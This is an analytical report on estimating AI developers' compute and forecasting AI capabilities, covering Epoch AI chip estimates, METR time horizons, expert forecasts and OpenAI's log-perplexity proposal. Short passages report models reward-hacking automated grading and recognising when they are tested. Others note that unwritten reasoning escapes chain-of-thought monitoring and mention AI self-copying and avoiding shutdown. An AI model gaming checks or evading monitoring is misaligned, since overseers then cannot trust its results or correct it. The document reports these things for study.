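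Anthropic had not disclosed its capacity, so Epoch AI used a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, which would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But the press reported that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year and OpenAI $16.3 billion, so Anthropic spent only 42 per cent as much. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. OpenAI also had a motive to distort the number when writing to investors. The memo does show that at least one frontier developer makes its own estimates of a rival's compute.

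Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these results:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

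If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical in percentage terms, these ranges imply about a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI had more compute than Google DeepMind, and about a 90 per cent chance that it had more than Anthropic. The DeepMind range is wide because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as advertising.

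### From a data centre to a training run

The compute used to train a single model is harder to estimate than a developer's total, and some laws use it to decide which models their rules cover. There are two standard formulas. The first needs the size of the model and of its training data:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The second formula needs only the hardware:

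Training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, to compare the two formulas. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reported 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, with utilisation of around 40 per cent. With a peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, the second formula gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 per cent more. Part of the difference may come from interruptions and from work outside the main run.

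Frontier developers now seldom publish the numbers needed for the first formula, and many model makers do not disclose the hardware they use either. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) examined the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform. It notes, for example, that the Chinese company DeepSeek has reportedly trained models on Huawei chips but has not disclosed this in its documentation. Outsiders often have to use the second formula and guess each input.

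Suppose a site has 946 MW of IT power and each H100e needs 1.4 kilowatts (kW). The site then has about 676,000 H100e. If each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the whole site trains one model for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the total is 676,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is more than 50 times the figure for Llama 3.1. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

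| Input | Starting value | Plausible alternatives | Training compute (10²⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 946 MW | 676–1,324 MW | 1.5–2.9 |
| Power per H100e | 1.4 kW | 1.45–0.83 kW | 2.0–3.6 |
| Peak speed per H100e, FLOP per second | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵–2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1–4.2 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30–50% | 1.6–2.6 |
| Duration | 90 days | 60–180 days | 1.4–4.2 |
| Share of the site used | 100% | 10–100% | 0.2–2.1 |

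The power range uses Epoch AI's factor of 1.4. The figures for power per H100e are Epoch AI's estimates for an actual H100 and for Nvidia's newer GB200, which does the work of about 2.5 H100s. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles peak speed because shorter numbers take less work. Epoch AI believes most frontier developers train this way. The ranges for utilisation, duration and share are illustrative.

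The run would use 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with every input at its lowest and 2.5 × 10²⁸, about 340 times as much, with every input at its highest. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so the realistic range is narrower. But no outsider knows what share of a site one training run uses, and satellite images cannot show it. According to Epoch AI, which compiled the table of developers, OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of models. A developer can also spread one run over several sites.

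### Earlier estimates and later official figures

Official figures have since made it possible to check several outside estimates.

| Quantity | Outside estimate | Official figure | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 chips sold by October 2025, excluding China | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell chips (the next generation), same period | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
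| Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.3 billion | 7% too low |
| Anthropic's compute deals, autumn 2026 | $782–807 billion | $1,045–1,070 billion | About 25% too low |

The errors in the Nvidia estimates partly cancel out. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, the estimates give about 7 per cent less computing power than the company's numbers. Nvidia's numbers are also imperfect. Its chief executive said the H100 and H200 had brought in $100 billion, while Epoch AI's reading of the accounts gives about $126 billion.

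The $7.3 billion comes from Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), which repeats figures from a leaked draft of the prospectus, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. Tom's Hardware estimated the total for compute deals by adding up the deals described in the October prospectus. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that MarketWatch reached the same upper figure. Both counts included deals with no fixed amount, so they should be compared with the official $895.4 billion plus the further $150–175 billion. They were too low mainly because the prospectus mentioned some deals without describing them.

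In late September, Reuters had reported a figure of at least $518 billion, based on an earlier draft. Anthropic kept signing contracts, so most of the rise since then need not mean that Reuters made an error. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later.

Anthropic's spending of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 offers a rough check on the estimate of its chips. At $1.50–2.50 per H100e per hour, the range Epoch AI assumes for 2024, that amount would have rented 0.8–1.4 million H100e on average. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, 1.19 million, falls within this range. This supports the estimate only roughly, because prices may have changed since 2024.

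Epoch AI also projected in June 2026 that the capex of five large technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Capex did overtake operating cash flow for at least four of them combined. Figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, put the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at negative $26 billion or lower.

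Outsiders have done worse at estimating what developers use their compute for. PitchBook (2026) inferred from compute data that Anthropic kept about 44 per cent of its second-quarter revenue after the direct costs of its service. The prospectus implies about 85 per cent for the first half of the year, or 66 per cent after fees to partners and marketing. PitchBook therefore overestimated those costs by a factor of 1.6 to 3.7, depending on what they include. A rival using the same data would have thought Anthropic had much less compute left for research than it did.

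### What compute figures leave out

None of these sources show safety work separately. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and its prospectus groups spending on safety research with spending on training more capable models. If a rival cut its safety work in half, neither its accounts nor satellite images would show the change.

Rented capacity also makes it harder to tell how much compute each developer uses. SpaceXAI's parent company rents some of its computing power to Anthropic and Google, so a new building it owns in Tennessee may strengthen a competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude and to OpenAI's models on their cloud services. Including the chips used for those sales can change the estimate for a developer by 10–25 per cent.

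Better algorithms are a larger source of error when compute is used to compare models' capabilities. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are one year ahead gets as much from its chips as a rival with 2.8 times as many. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a twelfth of the compute for the largest Llama 3.1, yet V3 scored as well or better on most of the tests that DeepSeek published.

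Data centres are harder to observe in China than in the United States because buildings often hide the substations and fewer permits are online. Epoch AI can still measure some sites. Its *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e, about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That is 2.1 kW per H100e. An analyst who assumed that the site used Nvidia's GB200 would have estimated about 206,000 H100e, two and a half times as many. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute unless cloud companies check who their customers are.

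Announced plans, by contrast, can lead observers to overestimate compute. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, and the Lambda contract may never deliver all of its capacity to Anthropic. Epoch AI therefore counts planned data centres only once construction has started. According to Finance.ua, SpaceX plans to invest $278 billion in its Colossus data centres in 2027, up from $88.1 billion planned for this year. A rival that mistook such a plan for finished capacity might rush unnecessarily.

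### How much a rival learns

Compute data reduce a developer's uncertainty about its rivals' resources more than anything else. The top of Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for OpenAI's compute is about 1.7 times the bottom, and for Google DeepMind's it is about 2.5 times. But these estimates describe December 2025 and came out in September 2026. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, and at that pace it would have grown another 2.7-fold before the estimate came out. Readers can partly adjust for this growth because OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

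The figures are most useful for ruling rivals out. A company with 10,000 H100e could put about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP into a 90-day run, less than a sixtieth of the worked example. Even DeepSeek's twelvefold advantage would not make up the difference, so a leading developer could reasonably leave such a company out of *p*, its estimated chance of being overtaken during a three-month delay for testing. The data are much less useful for comparing the leaders. The five in the table were all within a factor of three of one another, about the gain from one year of better algorithms, so a developer would learn almost nothing from the data about whether one of the other four was three weeks or a year behind.

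Compute data only slightly reduce uncertainty about the next capabilities. Large sites take up to two years to build, so outsiders can tell roughly when a training run of a given size will become possible, but they can't infer from the chips what the resulting model will be able to do. They can learn practically nothing from these data about how careful rivals are or how dangerous the technology is.

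## How capability is measured and forecast

Outsiders also test AI models, because data on chips alone does not show what a model can do. Most forecasts of AI progress now draw on either the nonprofit METR's time horizon or Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), two public series of test results.

### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. It measures how hard the tasks are. The model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

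METR pays people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. These people have about five years of experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took when checking the task. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

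Chance of success = 1/(1 + exp(−*b* × log₂(*H*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *H* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is one half. The 80 per cent horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. According to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points imply a *b* of about 0.565, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed at 66 per cent of one-hour tasks and 26 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

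The actual results are less smooth than the curve. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between runs only on the rest.

METR's human testers are also new to each task, so somebody who already knew the code would finish sooner. The tasks are tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and a definite right answer.

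### Too few long tasks, and some cheating

Models have improved faster than METR can write long tasks to test them. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, still only a small share of its suite of 228. By February, METR (2026) was calling the larger suite "nearly saturated", and since May its chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

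Suppose a model solves 20 of those 31 long tasks. If the tasks are independent and *b* is the same as for GPT-5, luck in the choice of tasks could easily make the estimated horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.5. METR's own ranges are not much narrower. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 4.9 hours, with a 95 per cent range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

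Models sometimes cheat by satisfying the automatic marking without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several people then decide whether to change the score. If the model in the example also passed three more long tasks by cheating, it would have 20 or 23 successes, depending on that decision. The higher count would lengthen its horizon by about three-quarters, equal to about three months of progress at recent rates, so a disagreement over marking could look like a lead of that size over a rival.

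The statistical method also matters more. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent and affected older models less. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold gain.

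The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47 per cent. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

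METR published its next attempt on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on work that needed judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

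### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids dependence on one set of tasks by combining the results of dozens of benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. It assumes that each model has one capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

Expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the published scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as results from other models link those tests. Only the differences between *C* and *D* affect the scores, so the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

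The formula also shows why an old benchmark stops being useful. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model that improves from 140 to 150 raises its score from 50 to 73 per cent, but a model that improves from 170 to 180 raises it only from 95 to 98. If the answer key is wrong on 3 per cent of the questions, the second improvement may not show. Epoch AI therefore has to keep adding harder tests, and the top of the index then depends on a few new ones that not every model has taken.

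A model with a high score may still be unable to do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

Both series also miss models that companies use internally before release, which affects whether progress seems to be speeding up. According to a 2026 report by IFP, an American think tank, Epoch AI's figures showed no recent acceleration as of August, but Anthropic's own index did. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's figures since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article. The two rates cover different periods, so the gap between them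 may not be due to unreleased models.

### Benchmarks and daily work

The strongest criticism of both series is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80 per cent horizon corresponds to a rise of about five ECI points. Naam used this relationship to estimate current horizons, then compared them with published results from OpenAI and Google on AI agents doing their own staff's research tasks. At 80 per cent success, he puts the real horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

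Some of that gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to the task. Naam cites estimates that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of three or four.

He also finds that the real horizon is growing far more slowly than the benchmark trend, but this depends on the choice of success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve like METR's drawn through each pair of figures gives these horizons:

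| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80 per cent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 18 months |

This is a crude fit, and the 80 per cent values lie well outside the range of the data. Staff may also have given their agents different kinds of work as the agents improved. Still, the fit suggests how the optimists and Naam can both be right. Agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, but remained unreliable on short ones. The second row is more useful to a rival who wants to know whether OpenAI can leave agents to work alone, while the first matters more if people check the results and discard the failures.

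### Working out a date from a trend

The simplest way to forecast is to assume that a trend will continue. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 3.8 times to reach that length.

| Time per doubling | Basis | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 338 days | January 2027 |
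| 4 months | Later estimates | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 745 days | February 2028 |

METR fitted the first and last rates in January 2026, before the correction that shortened recent horizons, so the 89-day rate in particular is probably a little too fast. An ECI rise of 14 points a year, at five points per doubling, gives a doubling every 4.3 months, which is a rough check on the middle row. The two series share many models, though, so they should agree to some extent anyway.

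The forecast date depends less on the starting point than on the growth rate. If the 12 hours were wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the date would move by about five months in either direction at four months per doubling. The dates produced by the three growth rates differ by 13 months. Requiring 80 per cent success also makes a large difference. Naam's version of METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours on that measure in early 2026. It would need 5.4 more doublings to reach a working month, which would happen around the end of 2027 at the same rate.

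None of this shows that the trend will continue. METR prefers an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 better than the alternatives METR tried, and because METR had seen no sign of a slowdown. But a curve that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, so METR could not have detected a coming ceiling from those data.

### Models of automated research

A second kind of forecast models how AI might speed up its own development. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models do more research work, which adds to the total research effort and so produces better models.

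Whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns to research. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research doubles the quality of AI software *r* times, and that monthly research is proportional to that quality. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, progress is exponential. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 21 per cent less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating until something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, stops it. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer and progress slows. Forecasters who agree about nearly everything else can therefore make very different predictions because of a modest difference in *r*, which nobody has measured well.

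METR has built a simple model of this kind, and IFP reports that it forecasts that over 99 per cent of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has a more detailed model. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI can do all of a leading laboratory's programming by March 2027 and far surpasses people within about another year.

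### Panels and open platforms

Other forecasters ask many people and report the median answer. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of more than 300 experts in computing, economics, industry and policy, along with superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast and revise their answer at any time.

Both methods can include factors that a trend line leaves out, such as regulation or a war over Taiwan. They are also slow to check, because a forecast about 2040 cannot be scored until then. The best evidence so far comes from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Its organisers later compared the forecasts with actual AI progress by mid-2025.

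| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than happened, and the people with the best general forecasting records were further off. A single surprise about language models could produce all four results in the table, so they are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. In a later study by the institute, the typical expert expected AI to match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025.

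Metaculus forecasters shortened their timelines early, by roughly four decades in four years. In 2020 they expected the first general AI system in about fifty years, and by the end of 2024 their median was 2031. By July 2026 the median had moved back slightly to October 2032, after eighteen months in which models improved quickly.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters who expected rapid progress have also been wrong. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly good reasons to think that AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, and expected AGI later than before. Six months after GPT-5's release, Claude Opus 4.6 passed the eight-hour mark.

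Early progress was also slower than *AI 2027* predicted. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the scenario called for a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, by the end of August 2025, when the best model scored about 75 per cent. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as predicted, although most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the programming milestone predicted for March 2027 would arrive about a year late.

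Another commenter had called GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against one of the project's growth curves, which predicted a four-hour horizon at the end of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the curve was only a few months early, though METR had changed its task suite in between. In November METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges this to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He adds that METR's team had not expected much acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

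Naam, by contrast, calculates that the original scenario overestimates the tasks AI can do in real research by a factor of more than 100. *AI 2027* therefore looks too fast when judged by 2025 benchmarks, too slow when judged by the pace of research in 2026, and far too fast when judged by the reliability of agents at work.

Even a forecast for a narrow measure can go wrong within months. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that models' time horizon for solving problems without writing out their reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 8 minutes to an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. Unwritten reasoning matters for safety because developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, and they would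 miss anything it worked out without doing so.

### Whether published forecasts have brought beliefs together

The published forecasts are still decades apart.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (spring 2026) | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel agrees that it does | 2050 |
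| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (spring 2026) | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | One system passes a long Turing test and several exams, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo (November 2026) | An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI | 2027 |

The panel's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel thinks is 80 per cent likely. Its overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and its overall median is later than 2050.

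Different definitions explain only a few years of the 23-year gap between the forecasts of the panel's experts and Kokotajlo. An intelligence explosion could start while AI was still bad at work such as law or nursing administration, but in *AI 2027* AI overtakes people at all such work within about a year of automating programming. A panel that accepted this scenario and Kokotajlo's date would expect its own strict definition to be met by about 2029, even allowing time for its members to agree. Most of the gap must therefore come from disagreement about how AI will develop. The panel may doubt that AI research will be automated soon, or that automating it would quickly lead to AI overtaking people at other work.

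METR's report on Anthropic made Davidson much more inclined to expect automated research early, but only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Better data on the pace of research could therefore bring forecasters closer to agreement on when research will be automated, while they still disagree widely about whether an explosion would follow.

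Kokotajlo's forecast has also moved both later and earlier. By the end of 2025 he expected the automation of programming around 2030. In November 2026 he wrote that the explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article describes others in AI safety, including some earlier sceptics, moving the same way after METR's report. Their views have converged in a sense, but they are a small group of people who know one another and were reacting to the same document. Even within that group, most still expect the extreme dangers to be a few years away.

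Direct experiments on persuasion are less encouraging. The 2022 tournament was designed to test whether people would change their minds. For several months, it put superforecasters and experts on the same teams and paid them for accuracy and for persuasive reasons. At the end, the typical superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the typical AI expert gave 3 per cent.

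The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller study with more discussion. It asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find the questions that divided them. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither side had moved much. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an organisation like METR would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

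Those studies were about catastrophe, which depends on much more than how fast capability grows, so people might agree more readily on a horizon for next year. They also do not show how companies would react, since the participants had no product to release. But they give some reason to doubt the third step of the hopeful argument, that competitors' estimates converge on the truth once they have the same information.

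When people do converge, their shared estimate may be no more accurate. In a Swiss experiment published in 2011, students estimated facts such as crime figures and could revise their answers after seeing what others had said. Their answers became much more alike, but the group was hardly more accurate. AI forecasters face a similar risk because many of them start from METR's chart. An error in its human task times would skew most of their forecasts in the same direction, and their agreement would make the result look more certain than it was.

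Readers may also be using different versions of a public series. IFP's report gives American policymakers a horizon doubling time of roughly seven months, which matches METR's original finding, while Newsroom America gives four months. From the same 12-hour start, the slower rate would put a month-long horizon in spring 2028, about a year later than the faster rate, so an official and a laboratory could both cite METR correctly and plan for different years.

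Publishing a conclusion without the evidence for it limits convergence further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Readers who trust METR's judgement could revise their views based on the report, but a sceptic quoted by Mother Jones objected that it "is missing too much". Full publication might not have settled the matter. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were still very unsure what to make of it after seeing it.

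## What laboratories publish about their own progress

Outsiders can test a model only when its developer lets them use it, so they usually learn about progress later than the developer does. In the autumn of 2026, several developers began to publish measurements they had previously kept private. The most revealing came from OpenAI, which on 22 November released the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT.

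### How log-perplexity works

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To score a model, a developer takes text that it kept out of the training data and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

Log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

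Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.03. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, or 2.8. Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* explains that a model has a perplexity of 10 if it always splits its probability equally among ten tokens, including the correct one. A model that correctly predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1.

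GPT-3.5's log-perplexity of about 0.99 is a perplexity of 2.7, if OpenAI uses natural logarithms as most developers do. (With base-2 logarithms it would be 2.0.)

Small differences in the score matter because they add up over a long text. If log-perplexity falls by 0.01, a 1,000-token passage becomes *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable. Better prediction also improves compression, since software can store a predictable token in fewer bits. A million tokens of code would take about 179 kilobytes at a log-perplexity of 0.99 and 144 kilobytes at 0.80. This is why Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor.

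### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI scored its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that Pachocki chose this sample because OpenAI relies on those numbers most, and that he concedes code is a poor guide to the general ability of much older models such as GPT-2. He links the scores to what the models could do:

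| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive use of written reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further abilities that OpenAI cannot yet name |

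OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. After it switched to a model at about 0.76, answers suddenly began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread.

A gradual improvement in prediction can plausibly have such an abrupt effect. If a proof has 200 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes 1.8 per cent of such proofs, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 13 per cent. But nobody could have predicted from the scores alone that mathematics would improve abruptly at 0.76, and Pachocki stresses that these thresholds were not clear in advance.

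The most informative point on OpenAI's chart for a competitor is probably an unreleased internal model. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, it scores better than GPT-6.2 Astra, which was already a huge improvement on GPT-5.2. A competitor could not have learned this from chip counts or public benchmarks. The chart also settled an argument among outsiders about whether larger pretraining runs had stopped producing better models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed it as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that they had not.

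### The proposed limits

Pachocki was willing to inform competitors because he wants developers to agree on common limits, which requires a shared measure. Under his proposal, developers would commit not to exceed a certain level, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, until they met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model by reading the reasoning it writes out. After meeting the milestone, developers would set the next limit.

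He expects the current methods of checking models to work less well over time, partly because models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. He also thinks AI-driven research could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. AI would help with safety research too, but he doubts it would help enough for that research to keep up.

A practical advantage of limiting log-perplexity rather than dangerous abilities is that developers can follow the score during training and forecast it from smaller runs, so they would know beforehand whether a planned run was likely to cross the limit. To limit a dangerous ability, somebody first has to think of it and design a test for it, and Pachocki says OpenAI may not be testing for whatever appears between 0.68 and 0.70.

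But the same ignorance makes the right limit hard to choose, because nobody can say whether 0.70 is too strict or far too lax without knowing what a model at that score can do. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. Developers would also have to agree on who decides whether they have met a milestone, which is harder to settle than whether a score is above or below a number.

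### Why the scores fell faster in 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra and Denain (2026) published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR. They plotted the scores by release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out the unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

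A developer would get from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range in about five or six months at the faster rate, or in 2.7 to 3.6 years at the slower rate. Anyone planning safety research around Pachocki's next threshold therefore needs to know whether the new rate will last.

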